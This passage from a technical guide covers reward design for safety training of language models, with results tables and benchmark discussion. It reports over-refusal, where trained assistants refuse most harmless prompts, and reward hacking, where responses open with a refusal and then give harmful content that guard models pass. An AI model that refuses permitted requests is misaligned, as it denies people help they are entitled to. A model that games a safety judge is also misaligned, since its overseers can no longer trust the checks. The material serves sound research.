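| Full instructions | 6 | Unsafe | 0 | −10 |
| Vague instructions | 4 | Unsafe | 0 | −10 |
| Explanation of the danger, with a safe alternative | 2 | Safe | 1 | 2 |
| Bare refusal | −3 | Safe, refusal | 1 | −5 |

The safety-only reward can't tell the explanation from the bare refusal. The hybrid puts them seven points apart.

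### Why the order of the caps matters

Suppose every response the assistant writes to a prompt is either unsafe or a refusal. Refusals get a reward of −5 and unsafe responses get −10, so training favours refusing. It would favour unsafe responses if the two rewards were swapped.

The order in which the rule checks the cases also matters, because a response can be both unsafe and a refusal. For example, it might open with "I can't help with that" and then give the harmful instructions anyway. The hybrid checks for harm first, so this response gets at most −10. If it checked for refusals first, adding a token refusal to an unsafe response could raise its reward by five points.

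*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with rewards from the guard model WildGuard. In one of two runs, responses that a separate judge found harmful but WildGuard confidently passed rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of responses to harmful prompts. Most of the responses that caused this increase began with a refusal and then supplied what the user wanted. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses "unsafe". Checking for harm first is the right design, but it doesn't help when the guard misses the harm.

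The effect of the caps also depends on the level of the helpfulness scores, because the caps are only upper limits. A refusal with a helpfulness score of −12 keeps that score and ranks below an unsafe answer at −10. Pairwise training leaves the level of a reward model's scores arbitrary, so a developer who applied the rule to a different helpfulness model would have to choose new caps.

### When refusing is right

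The rule caps the reward for correct refusals as well as needless ones. The Qwen team trained only on harmful prompts, so refusing was often acceptable, but a refusal still earned at most −5.

The cap is meant to push the assistant towards safe partial answers. In the team's example, a user asks how somebody might stage a relative's fall down the stairs, supposedly for a thriller. Before training, the assistant wrote a plot that included a mechanism hidden in one of the steps. After training, it left out the method and suggested working on the character's motive, planting false leads and showing the consequences.

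Some requests have no harmless part, though. If somebody asks for stolen card numbers, a short refusal may be the best reply, but the rule ranks it below any unflagged reply with a helpfulness score above −5, which could include a vague change of subject.

The cap also depends on which responses the guard classifies as refusals. On the WildGuardTest test set, the 4-billion-parameter guard found 98.4% of refusals, but about one in six of the responses it marked as refusals weren't. If those mistakes include answers that decline one part of a request and help with the rest, the cap limits the reward for responses that training should encourage.

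### Results on Qwen3-4B

The team had Qwen3-4B write eight responses to each harmful prompt and dropped the prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe. It then trained the assistant with a method related to GRPO, once with reasoning ("thinking") off and once with it on. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones.

The team graded the assistant with WildGuard and a much larger Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, to avoid using the same guard as in training. Arena-Hard compares answers to open-ended requests, while AIME tests mathematics, LiveCodeBench coding, and GPQA science. All figures are percentages.

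| Measure | No thinking: before | Safety-only | Hybrid | Thinking: before | Safety-only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, by WildGuard | 64.7 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 59.0 | 100.0 | 97.4 |
| Safe, by Qwen3-235B | 47.5 | 99.7 | 86.5 | 43.8 | 99.7 | 83.4 |
| Refusals | 12.9 | 96.6 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 95.2 | 6.2 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 9.5 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 13.7 | 11.7 | 16.6 |
| AIME | 19.1 | 19.5 | 18.2 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 63.5 |
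| LiveCodeBench | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.7 | 48.4 | 46.7 | 47.5 |
| GPQA | 41.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 55.9 | 53.1 | 51.2 |

With the safety-only reward, the assistant learned to refuse nearly everything. The report doesn't split refusals between harmful and harmless prompts, but if the 96.6% refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the assistant refused about 2,135 of them. Only 2,000 prompts were harmful, so it would have refused at least about 135 of the 210 harmless ones, or 64%.

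The hybrid's 5.3% refusal rate is less informative than it looks for the same reason. It amounts to about 117 refusals on a test set in which nine-tenths of the prompts are harmful. The assistant rarely refused outright, even when it had good reason to, but all of its refusals could in principle have been on harmless prompts.

The two judges also disagree about how safe the hybrid is. When it responded without thinking, WildGuard rated 1.9% of its responses unsafe, while Qwen3-235B rated 13.5% unsafe. They hardly disagree about the safety-only version, presumably because refusals are easy to judge. The hybrid writes real answers to harmful prompts, which leaves more room for mistakes by both the assistant and the judges.

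Qwen3-235B's figure is probably the more trustworthy of the two. Guard models tend to miss the same things. Lee and colleagues found 30 harmful responses that Jev, a commercial safety judge, had confidently passed, and WildGuard also missed 16 of them. An assistant trained against one guard may therefore look safer to another guard than it really is. Qwen3-235B isn't fully independent either, since an earlier version helped label Qwen3Guard's training data.

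The capability scores are mixed. The hybrid did better on Arena-Hard in both modes, but with thinking its GPQA score fell by 4.7 points and its AIME score by 2.1. These drops are fairly small compared with the safety gain.

The experiment doesn't show how much the refusal cap contributed. Unlike the safety-only reward, the hybrid has both a helpfulness score and caps, and a good helpfulness model would already rank a bare refusal below a useful partial answer. A run with the cap on unsafe responses but none on refusals would have separated the two effects.

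### Which models collapse into refusing

A reward based only on a guard model doesn't always end this way. *Don't Walk the Line* rewarded four assistants during training for how far the guard's probability of "unsafe" was from 0.5. A blatantly dangerous response earns as much as a clearly safe one, so this isn't a plain safety reward, but a bare refusal still earns close to the maximum.

The smallest assistant, with 0.5 billion parameters, ended up refusing nearly everything. Its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24 on a scale from 1 to 4, and its overall helpfulness fell by 34%. The other three, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, became slightly more helpful on harmless prompts and less harmful overall.

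The paper suggests that the small model lacked the capacity to optimise the reward in any other way. Size can't be the only cause, though, because the helpfulness of the 7-billion-parameter assistant dropped from 2.99 to 2.10 when the researchers replaced the guard with a weaker one, ShieldGemma-2B.

Qwen3-4B's training prompts were probably also a major cause of its collapse. They were all harmful, so training never rewarded the model for answering an ordinary question normally. In *Don't Walk the Line*, 3,000 of the 7,880 prompts were ordinary instructions, and the larger models' usual answers to such prompts already earned nearly the full reward, so these models had little to gain by refusing.

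Larger models do seem to help under other rewards. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes enlarging the model used for safety training from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters with the same data and recipe. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by only 3.1%.

### Penalising only needless refusals

A developer who knows which training prompts are harmless can limit the refusal penalty to needless refusals. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a reward of 0 or 1. Any safe response to a harmful prompt earns 1, including a refusal, but a response to a harmless prompt earns 1 only if it is safe and not a refusal.

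*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (February 2026) uses a similar composite reward but gives partial credit. A refusal earns full credit on a harmful prompt but only a third on a sensitive but permissible one. Unlike Qwen's hybrid, this reward doesn't push the assistant to offer more than a refusal to every dangerous request.

The researchers first taught Qwen3-4B to look up written safety rules by imitating examples, then trained it with this reward:

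| Stage | Safe responses | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 65.7% | 6.0% |
| After imitation | 96.0% | 16.3% |
| After GRPO with the composite reward | 99.1% | 4.4% |

Imitation produced most of the safety gain but also many needless refusals, which reinforcement learning then removed. Training with the reward alone, without the imitation stage and the rule lookup, left safety more than 10 points lower. Qwen3Guard supplied both the reward and the test results, so the figures may be somewhat inflated.

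Like routing, these methods depend on labelling prompts correctly, and they also need suitable rewards for ambiguous prompts. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a deliberately flawed reward that adds 2.0 points for refusing an ambiguous prompt and only 0.5 for answering it, so an assistant that can't tell what the user wants scores highest by refusing. A revised version gives −0.2 for refusing and 0.5 for answering, which removes the incentive to refuse.

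The size of the penalty matters too. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) computes the reward as a weighted sum of other scores minus a penalty for refusing harmless requests. In early experiments with roughly equal weights on safety and over-refusal, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with dangerous requests. The final version therefore gives safety a much larger weight.

Instead of adding a separate refusal penalty, a developer can limit the reward a response gets for safety alone. On harmless prompts, *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) takes the minimum of several scores, so a safe but useless response can't get a high reward.

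Penalizing refusals of harmless requests may not be enough to prevent them if few training tasks are harmless. The Beam reward marked these refusals as failures, but a large majority of the tasks were harmful, and compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5% in relative terms during reinforcement learning, while refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3%.

### Caps or graded scores

A cap is simple, with no weights to fit, and very hard for helpfulness to offset. A dangerous answer gets −10 whether its helpfulness score is 5 or 500. A weighted sum doesn't guarantee this. If the scores are multiplied instead, the more helpful of two dangerous answers can still get the higher reward when their safety scores are small but positive.

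But the reward then depends heavily on which side of the guard's boundary a response falls. Suppose four safe answers to a question about medicines have helpfulness scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the guard wrongly flags the best one. Its reward drops from 4 to −10, and its advantage under GRPO drops from 1.16 to −1.49. The error also increases the group's standard deviation, which shrinks the differences in advantage among the other three answers. The gap between those scoring 3 and 1 falls from 1.55 to 0.33.

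Guard models draw that boundary in different places. WildGuard fits the labels in one public dataset well but is far too strict for another. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label is meant to address this by letting developers count such responses as either safe or unsafe, but either choice still leaves a sharp cutoff between the two.

The cap is also the same for a careless sentence and a complete bomb recipe. If every response to a prompt is unsafe and has a helpfulness score above −10, they all get −10 and the assistant learns nothing from them, even if some are much worse than others. OpenAI's severity-graded safety score can separate minor violations from serious ones. A developer using Qwen3Guard could make a coarser version of this distinction by giving "controversial" responses their own cap, between −5 and −10.

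Lee and colleagues compared a graded safety reward with a thresholded one, both from the same judge, Jev. On harmful prompts, the graded reward was 1 minus Jev's probability that the response was harmful. The thresholded reward was 1 if that probability was below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. They trained Llama-3.1-8B twice with each reward. Before training, HarmBench attacks on the model succeeded 28.7% of the time.

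| Measure | Graded reward | Thresholded reward |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks that succeeded | 4.0% and 15.3% | 16.3% and 16.7% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 6.0% and 7.2% | 4.8% and 2.8% |
| Harmful prompts where all eight rewards were equal | 70–75% | 92% |

The graded reward gave the assistant something to learn from on about three or four times as many harmful prompts as the thresholded reward did. The thresholded reward increased the share of responses that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe, by 1.5 and 1.7 points. Under the graded reward, that share fell in all 11 runs, which included other settings and a second model.

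This is decent but not overwhelming evidence for grading. The graded version's second run was barely safer than the thresholded ones on HarmBench, and the thresholded assistants refused fewer harmless XSTest prompts. Human annotators also checked responses from two graded runs. Of the responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial, they found only 13.3% to be harmful.

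Qwen's hybrid should produce fewer ties than a plain 0-or-1 reward, because responses that avoid both caps still differ in helpfulness. Finer grading may help more when the assistant can take actions as well as write text. *RUBAS* compared its graded criteria for software agents with rewards from a guard model and from simple rules. On Qwen3-8B, the average risk score fell from 52.7% to 26.0% with the guard model, 24.2% with the rules and 15.9% with the graded criteria. On GLM-4.7-Flash, training with either of the coarser rewards broke down, with failures such as repetitive text or missing tool calls, while training with the graded criteria continued to work.

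## Choosing a rule by scoring the same responses under each

A developer can compare combination rules before training anything by calculating the reward each rule would give to a few scored responses. The example here uses invented scores for two requests, one harmful and one that is harmless but sounds alarming. Because of how the second request sounds, the safety model scores a full answer to it slightly lower.

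| Request | Response | Helpfulness score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Full compliance | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Harmful | Safe partial answer | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Harmful | Bare refusal | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Harmless | Full answer | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Harmless | Bare refusal | 0.05 | 0.99 |

Sums, penalties and caps usually work on unbounded scores, so the next table uses the logits of these scores for those rules. A safety score of 0.5 has a logit of zero, which is the boundary between safe and unsafe. Bold marks the highest reward for each request.

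| Rule | Harmful: full compliance | Harmful: safe partial answer | Harmful: bare refusal | Harmless: full answer | Harmless: bare refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2's rule, prompt tagged | 0.05 | 0.90 | **0.98** | 0.80 | **0.99** |
| Llama 2's rule, prompt untagged | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.10 | **0.95** | 0.05 |
| R1's rule, helpfulness dataset | **0.95** | 0.60 | 0.10 | **0.95** | 0.05 |
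| Sum of logits, equal weights | 0.00 | **2.60** | 1.69 | **4.33** | 1.65 |
| Sum with a bent safety score | −2.94 | **1.57** | −0.61 | **3.81** | −1.22 |
| Penalty on violations only, multiplier 1 | 0.00 | **0.41** | −2.20 | **2.94** | −2.94 |
| Product | 0.05 | **0.54** | 0.10 | **0.76** | 0.05 |
| Logarithm of the product | −3.05 | **−0.62** | −2.32 | **−0.27** | −3.01 |
| Caps of −10 and −5 | −10 | **0.41** | −5 | **2.94** | −5 |
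| Caps, partial answer counted as a refusal | −10 | **−5** | **−5** | **2.94** | −5 |

The first row also gives R1's rewards for prompts in its safety dataset. The sum of logits is Safe RLHF's reward when its multiplier is 1.

Under Llama 2's rule, tagging the harmful request makes the result worse, because the bare refusal then ranks first. Without the tag, the gate catches the compliant answer and the safe partial answer ranks first. On the harmless request, the refusal ranks first only if the prompt is wrongly tagged.

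### How much room the weights leave

The equal weights in the table happen to rank the safe partial answer first, but a sum of logits does this only if safety's weight relative to helpfulness is between about 0.49 and 1.54. Below that range compliance ranks first, and above it the bare refusal does. Safe RLHF's multiplier changes during training and could easily leave this range for a while.

The range is narrow because the logit turns the refusal's small lead in safety, 0.98 versus 0.90, into a gap of 1.69. Adding the original 0-to-1 scores gives a much wider range, from 0.41 to 6.25.

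Transforming the safety score with a logarithm, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues do, has a similar effect. It reduces the refusal's safety advantage from 1.69 to 0.43, and the range becomes 0.36 to about 6.1.

A developer can calculate the range for each of a few hundred real prompts and choose a weight that falls inside as many ranges as possible. If the ranges hardly overlap, no single weight will work well, and changing the rule is probably better than continuing to tune the weight.

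### When the safety scores are wrong

The example so far assumes that the safety model is roughly right. The next table shows which response ranks first under each of three kinds of error. In the first, the safety model scores the compliant answer 0.20 instead of 0.05. In the second, it scores the full answer to the harmless request 0.10 instead of 0.80. In the third, it is overconfident, with all its logits twice as large as they should be.

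| Rule | Compliance scored 0.20 | Harmless answer scored 0.10 | Overconfident: harmful request | Overconfident: harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2's rule, prompt untagged | Compliance | Full answer | Partial answer | Full answer |
| Sum of logits, equal weights | Partial answer | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| Penalty on violations, multiplier 1 | Compliance | Full answer | Partial answer | Full answer |
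| Penalty on violations, multiplier 15 | Partial answer | Refusal | Partial answer | Full answer |
| Product | Partial answer | Full answer | Partial answer | Full answer |
| Caps | Partial answer | Refusal | Partial answer | Full answer |

The first error is enough to get the compliant answer past Llama 2's gate, so it receives its full helpfulness score of 0.95. The caps still work under this error because the answer still counts as unsafe, but they fail under the second error, a false alarm, which lowers a good answer's score below that of a refusal.

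Overconfidence is a realistic worry. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. Even the best guard model's expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, averaged 11.4% on responses. Lee and colleagues found smaller errors on one newer test, 5.6% for WildGuard and 1.4% for Jev, so the problem depends on the model and the data.

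Doubling the safety logits has the same effect on a sum as doubling the safety weight from 1 to 2, which puts the weight outside the workable range. Doubling the logits hardly affects the product, because the safety scores of safe responses can't rise above 1.

The product does best in this table only because the assistant wrote a safe partial answer. Without that answer, the first error would put compliance ahead of the refusal, 0.19 to 0.10.

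### The same test on real responses

A developer needs a large sample of the assistant's own responses to measure how often a rule fails, since invented scores can only show how it fails. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison in *FACES* for a model that offers emotional support. They scored 1,829 responses to 369 prompts on five qualities, including the choice of support strategy and the quality of the final reply. They then selected the top quarter under each of four rules and counted how many of the selected responses were "critical failures", meaning they ranked in the bottom quarter for strategy or for the reply.

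| Rule | Critical failures in the top quarter | Average strategy score | Average reply score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five scores | 2.4% | 0.325 | 0.328 |
| Geometric mean | 0.0% | 0.313 | 0.317 |
| Lowest of the five scores | 0.0% | 0.314 | 0.311 |
| Average of three scores, multiplied by strategy and reply | 0.0% | 0.343 | 0.346 |

They trained with the last rule, which the test somewhat favours because the rule gives extra influence to the two scores that define a failure. As a check, they compared the 11 failures that the plain average had let through with the top quarter of responses under the last rule, using three measures that didn't come from the same judge. The failures were 3% to 9% worse on all three, but 11 responses is a small sample.

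The results within each prompt are less reassuring. A critical failure received the highest advantage in 14.9% of the groups under the plain average and in 11.1% under the last rule, though some of these groups probably contained no better response. A developer who plans to use GRPO should therefore compare responses within each prompt, as GRPO does, as well as across the whole sample.

### Why the ranking doesn't predict training

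The order of the responses below the top one also matters. If the three responses to the harmful request form a GRPO group and the reward is the safety score alone, the advantages are −1.15 for compliance, 0.50 for the partial answer and 0.65 for the refusal. Training at first encourages both safe responses, but once the assistant stops complying, only those two remain in the group and the partial answer's advantage drops to −0.71. If the reward is the product of the two scores, the partial answer's advantage is positive in both groups.

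The size of the reward differences also matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow if the reward varies little among the responses the assistant currently writes, however accurately it ranks them. Suppose the assistant complies with the harmful request 98 times out of 100 and gives the partial answer twice. Both rules rank the partial answer first, but the standard deviation of the reward is 0.07 with the product and 1.46 with the caps. GRPO's rescaling can remove that difference.

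Chance also has a large effect on the results of training. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B twice with the same reward, which combined Jev's probability of harm with a helpfulness term on other prompts, and changed only the random seed. After one run, the model refused 70.2% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, and after the other it refused 26.6%, compared with 17.9% before training. Scoring a fixed set of responses takes little compute and can eliminate bad rules, but choosing between the remaining rules requires training with each one on more than one seed.

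### Which rule suits which situation

If a developer can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, the simplest choice for harmless prompts is to use the helpfulness score alone, so that false alarms from the safety model don't affect the reward. On harmful prompts, the safety score alone is a good reward only if refusing is the best response. The product of the two scores is better for requests that have a safe, useful answer. It also reduces the harm from tagging errors, because when a harmless request is wrongly tagged as harmful, a full answer still scores 0.76 and a refusal 0.05.

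Good tags are hard to get. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, safety datasets differ more in which prompts they label unsafe than in which responses. The report suggests this is because some datasets accept borderline prompts on the assumption that the answer will be safe, while others are designed to block them at the start. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* notes that OpenAI's classifier for testing safe completions leaned towards caution and labelled some arguably dual-use prompts malicious.

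Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores works well when they are calibrated to have a meaningful zero, especially if the safety model is accurate about clearly unsafe responses. Ordinary pairwise scores need either a sum with fitted weights or the log-sigmoid rule of Wang and colleagues, which compares each score with a reference response's score.

The reference needs to be chosen carefully. In the example, the logarithm of the product puts the full answer to the harmless request 2.7 points above the refusal. If the refusal becomes the safety reference, the gap shrinks to 0.4 because the full answer is now penalized heavily for being slightly less safe. If the full answer's safety score were slightly lower, the refusal would score higher overall.

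Caps suit a developer whose guard model rarely flags good answers and can distinguish a partial answer from a bare refusal. If the guard model counts a partial answer as a refusal, both responses score −5, so the assistant isn't rewarded for including the useful part.

*SafeSearch* (2025), which describes safety training for search agents, gives an example of this kind of mistake. A user asked about chemicals that would imitate a dangerous reaction for a video. The agent declined to help imitate dangerous reactions but offered safe alternatives that would still look impressive. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4 with the standard OR-Bench instructions, labelled the response a refusal.

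A graded scale could reduce these errors. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* includes a judge prompt with five levels of refusal. A response that declines the exact request but offers a useful safe alternative is at level 2, and a plain refusal is at level 3. A developer could apply the cap only at level 3 and above.

**A required average limit.** Some developers have to keep harm below a stated rate, such as 10% of responses to harmful prompts. A changing multiplier is the natural choice, but the safety model's average then has to be right, not just its ranking. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, shows why. The multiplier settles when the *measured* rate equals the limit $\varepsilon$, so if the scorer overstates the true rate by $b$, the true rate settles at

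$$\varepsilon - b$$

With a 10% limit on the harm rate, a scorer that understates the rate by 3 percentage points allows a true rate of 13%. A scorer that overstates it by 16 points would require a true rate of −6%, which is impossible, so the multiplier keeps rising until it reaches its maximum.

Han ran into the second problem while training a small vision-language model with 10% limits on both harm and over-refusal. On harmless requests, the refusal rate was 18% according to the scorer but 2% according to the labels. The over-refusal multiplier therefore kept rising and pushed the model to refuse less, which worked against the limit on harm. Han fitted a correction on labelled training responses, and about 200 labels per question were enough to reduce the error to about one percentage point. Han applied the correction to the limits and penalties but kept the raw scores for the rest of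 the reward.

On new attacks, the harm rate averaged over three runs was 8.9% with no limit, 7.6% with uncorrected limits and 4.8% with corrected ones. Over-refusal rose from 1.3% to 4.0%, but the test had only 100 harmless requests, so the increase is about three requests.

GRPO can also cancel the multiplier. On harmful prompts, Han's uncorrected reward is

$$R = 1 - (1+\lambda)\,p$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability of harm. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, which contains the same factor of $1+\lambda$, so raising $\lambda$ changes nothing. In runs with this flaw, the multiplier climbed above 3 and harm was 10.2%, no better than with no limit. The method in Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, avoids the problem by normalising separately, like GDPO, before applying the multipliers. Han's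 4.8% comes from runs that used it.

Han averages harm over harmful prompts only, so adding harmless prompts to the training set doesn't loosen the limit. But Chittepu and colleagues consider average limits inadequate when rare, severe failures matter most. In that case, a penalty on each violation is safer, even if the developer must also meet an average limit.

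## Measuring refusals and harm, and tracing a bad result to its cause

After training, a developer needs at least three sets of prompts to measure how often the assistant causes harm and how often it refuses without good reason. The developer uses harmful requests to measure the unsafe-response rate, and harmless requests that sound alarming to measure over-refusal where it is most likely. Ordinary requests, such as recipes and homework questions, show whether the assistant has become worse at everyday tasks.

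The prompt sets need different sizes. If an assistant refuses 6% of 250 alarming-sounding prompts, the margin of error is about 3 points, so another assistant that refuses 8% may be no worse. Refusals of ordinary prompts are so rare that a set of 250 may contain none. An assistant that gives no unsafe responses to 200 harmful prompts could still have a true unsafe-response rate of about 1.5%.

Synthetic prompts and real conversations also expose different failures. OpenAI's GPT-Live system card says that its synthetic tests cover rare, deliberate attacks, while real conversations are longer and more ambiguous. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports results on difficult real conversations because models already had nearly perfect scores on its older tests. It chose conversations that its existing models had handled badly, so the error rates don't show how often the models fail in everyday use.

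### Choosing the judges

The reward models used in training make poor judges of the trained assistant, because training pushes it towards whatever they overrate. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) had three language models vote on each response and excluded judges from any company whose models they were testing. When they later added an NVIDIA model, they replaced the panel because one of its judges came from NVIDIA.

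Harm and refusal also need separate judges. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a guard model correctly labels a needless refusal "safe", so its labels can't be used to detect over-refusal. Treating every non-refusal as harmful is also a mistake. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports low refusal rates for Anthropic's models on harmful prompts, but many of the responses directed the user to support services without formally refusing. The classifier counted these responses as engaging with the request, although they didn't comply with it.

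Even judges that measure the same quality can disagree about its level, as two did about the safety of Qwen's hybrid. Judges are often more reliable for comparisons. When *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) scored the same responses with Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation tool, the two gave different safety rates but ranked the training methods in the same order.

### How XSTest works

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word with a second, dangerous meaning, such as "coke". Others ask about gutting a fish, building a weapon in Minecraft, the definition of a drug, a historical atrocity or James Bond's social security number.

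The 200 harmful prompts are small edits of the harmless ones, for example changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". An assistant that reacts only to the word "kill" will get one of these two wrong. There are fewer harmful prompts than harmless ones because each harmful prompt about discrimination or privacy is the counterpart of two harmless ones.

The researchers sorted responses by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. A partial refusal might warn that killing time is wrong and then suggest ways to pass the time at an airport. A response that only offers an alternative counts as a full refusal, which is reasonable here because the original question was harmless and should have been answered.

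The measured refusal rate depends on the judge. For Llama 2-Chat with its original system prompt, people counted full or partial refusals on 59.6% of the harmless prompts. GPT-4 found 36.0%, and a program that looked for phrases such as "I cannot" found 48.4%. The program also counted a reply that began by expressing sorrow about the user's dead hamster as a refusal. All three methods ranked the five tested models in the same order, but XSTest scores from different papers may not be comparable.

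XSTest contains only short, standalone questions in English. Röttger and colleagues say that it can reveal a weakness but can't prove a general strength. Its harmful prompts are there mainly to catch assistants that comply with everything, so they can't replace a proper safety test.

### Newer tests

Researchers still use XSTest. Bocconi University reports that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted it, and *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* used it in November 2026. But *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that it may have become too easy for leading models.

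One successor, *OR-Bench* (2024), has 80,000 automatically generated borderline prompts, plus 600 toxic prompts to catch assistants that never refuse. Among the 32 models tested, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

*SSP-Bench* (2026), which generates new questions, found a similar pattern, with a correlation of 0.836 between models' safety scores and their over-refusal rates. A new combination rule that reduces over-refusal may therefore do so only by making the model less safe. A fair test compares the new rule with several settings of the old one to see whether any gives the same balance of safety and over-refusal.

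*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extended XSTest to 12 types of prompt, with 340 harmless and 240 harmful examples. It also added 30 scenarios, such as a debate in an ethics course or a game set in a magical world, with 20 prompts each. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused only 3.9% of the single harmless prompts, but in the scenarios it fully complied with a little over 60% of prompts on average. Some of those refusals may be defensible, because many of the prompts would be unsafe outside the scenario and a fictional setting is a common way to get around safety training.

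*RefusalBench* changes the danger of a request while keeping the task the same. Each of its 47 sets asks for the same kind of protein-design work on a harmless human protein, on one from a serious pathogen and on one from a tightly controlled pathogen or toxin. Refusal rates across 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Weidener and colleagues also calculated Youden's J, which here rewards a model for refusing the most dangerous requests and answering the harmless ones:

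$$J = \text{refusal rate on dangerous prompts} - \text{refusal rate on harmless prompts}$$

Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. J counts refusing requests in the most dangerous category as correct, which a scientist with a legitimate project might dispute. It also classifies each response as either a refusal or not, although nine of 18 leading models often hedged but still gave some help with requests in that category.

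*BLINDSPOT* (2026) checks the actions of assistants that use tools, as well as their words. One judge looks for unsafe actions, such as sharing restricted data. Another decides whether a refusal was justified, for instance because the assistant lacked a required approval.

### Meta's own results for Llama 2-Chat

Touvron and colleagues tested Llama 2-Chat on about 2,000 adversarial prompts, 623 of which involved several turns of conversation. Three people rated each response from 1 to 5, and a response counted as a safety violation if at least two of them gave it a 1 or 2. Llama 2-Chat's violation rates, which appear only in a chart, were comparable to or lower than those of ChatGPT and three open models. Touvron and colleagues warn that their content standards probably favoured their own models.

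The ratings also show why a violation rate should be reported with a measure of helpfulness. Falcon, one of the open models, had about the same violation rate as the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, but its average rating was 3.88, compared with 4.45 for Llama 2-Chat. Falcon's answers were usually one or two sentences long, which made them less likely to contain harmful content but also less helpful.

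To measure false refusals, Meta trained a classifier to detect refusals and ran it on responses from six versions of the model, trained with between 0% and 100% of the available safety data. As the share of safety data increased, the false-refusal rate on ordinary helpfulness prompts rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight. On 210 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe, it rose from 15% to 27%.

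If 2% of a service's requests resembled the 210 borderline prompts and the rest resembled the ordinary ones, then at the highest false-refusal rates, the service would wrongly refuse about 0.6% of all requests. Nearly all of those refusals would go to people whose questions sounded alarming.

Meta also scored the six versions with its own two reward models. The average safety score rose with more safety data, and the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. A developer who looked only at those averages would have missed the extra refusals.

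### Llama 2-Chat with and without its system prompt

Röttger and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat with and without Meta's original system prompt, which told the assistant to be safe. Meta later stopped recommending that prompt, partly in response to an earlier version of these results.

| XSTest prompts | Response | With system prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Full refusal | 38.0% | 14.0% |
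| Harmless | Partial refusal | 21.6% | 15.6% |
| Harmful | Full refusal | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful | Partial refusal | 0.5% | 2.5% |

Removing the system prompt cut full refusals of harmless questions by 24 points, and the model still didn't fully comply with any harmful request. The prompt therefore had almost no safety benefit on this test, although it might have helped against jailbreaks, which XSTest doesn't include.

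The assistant did worst on questions with a safe context, such as video games. It fully refused 96% of them with the system prompt and 60% without it. For example, it wouldn't help a user beat their partner at checkers, though it would explain how to build a weapon in Minecraft.

A system prompt can matter as much in a model with hardly any safety training. Adding one to Mistral 7B raised its rate of full refusals from 23.5% to 87.5% on harmful requests and from 0.8% to 9.6% on harmless ones.

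### Why the two reward models can't take all the blame

Llama 2-Chat's refusals don't show that its piecewise rule is at fault. Most of the full refusals disappeared when Röttger and colleagues removed the system prompt without changing the trained model. The remaining 14% do come from training, but several parts of Meta's training could have caused them.

One possible cause of false refusals is the fine-tuning data. Touvron and colleagues describe their safety-data experiment as part of the RLHF stage, but the procedure they give is supervised fine-tuning of the pretrained model for two epochs. If they followed that procedure, the piecewise rule did not contribute to the rise in false refusals on the borderline prompts from 15% to 27%.

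*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also found that fine-tuning data can cause false refusals. It compared training on examples that state a refusal and explain it to training on examples that give only the explanation. Leaving out the stated refusal reduced false refusals, and harmful compliance didn't consistently increase on any of four further safety tests.

Context distillation is another possible cause. In an example from Touvron and colleagues, a user asks why other people think the user likes fried chicken. The ordinary response offers possible reasons, while the distilled one lectures the user about racial assumptions. Meta used the method only on adversarial prompts, but some of those may have been harmless.

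The safety reward model probably contributed too. When a user asked what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like, the version trained with all the safety data treated the question as sexual and declined to answer. The safety model scored that refusal 0.92. The version trained with no safety data gave a harmless answer that described a Thai dish instead of the dessert, and the safety model scored it only 0.53. On a tagged prompt, the piecewise rule would therefore have rewarded the refusal. We can't tell from this one example how often the safety model made this mistake.

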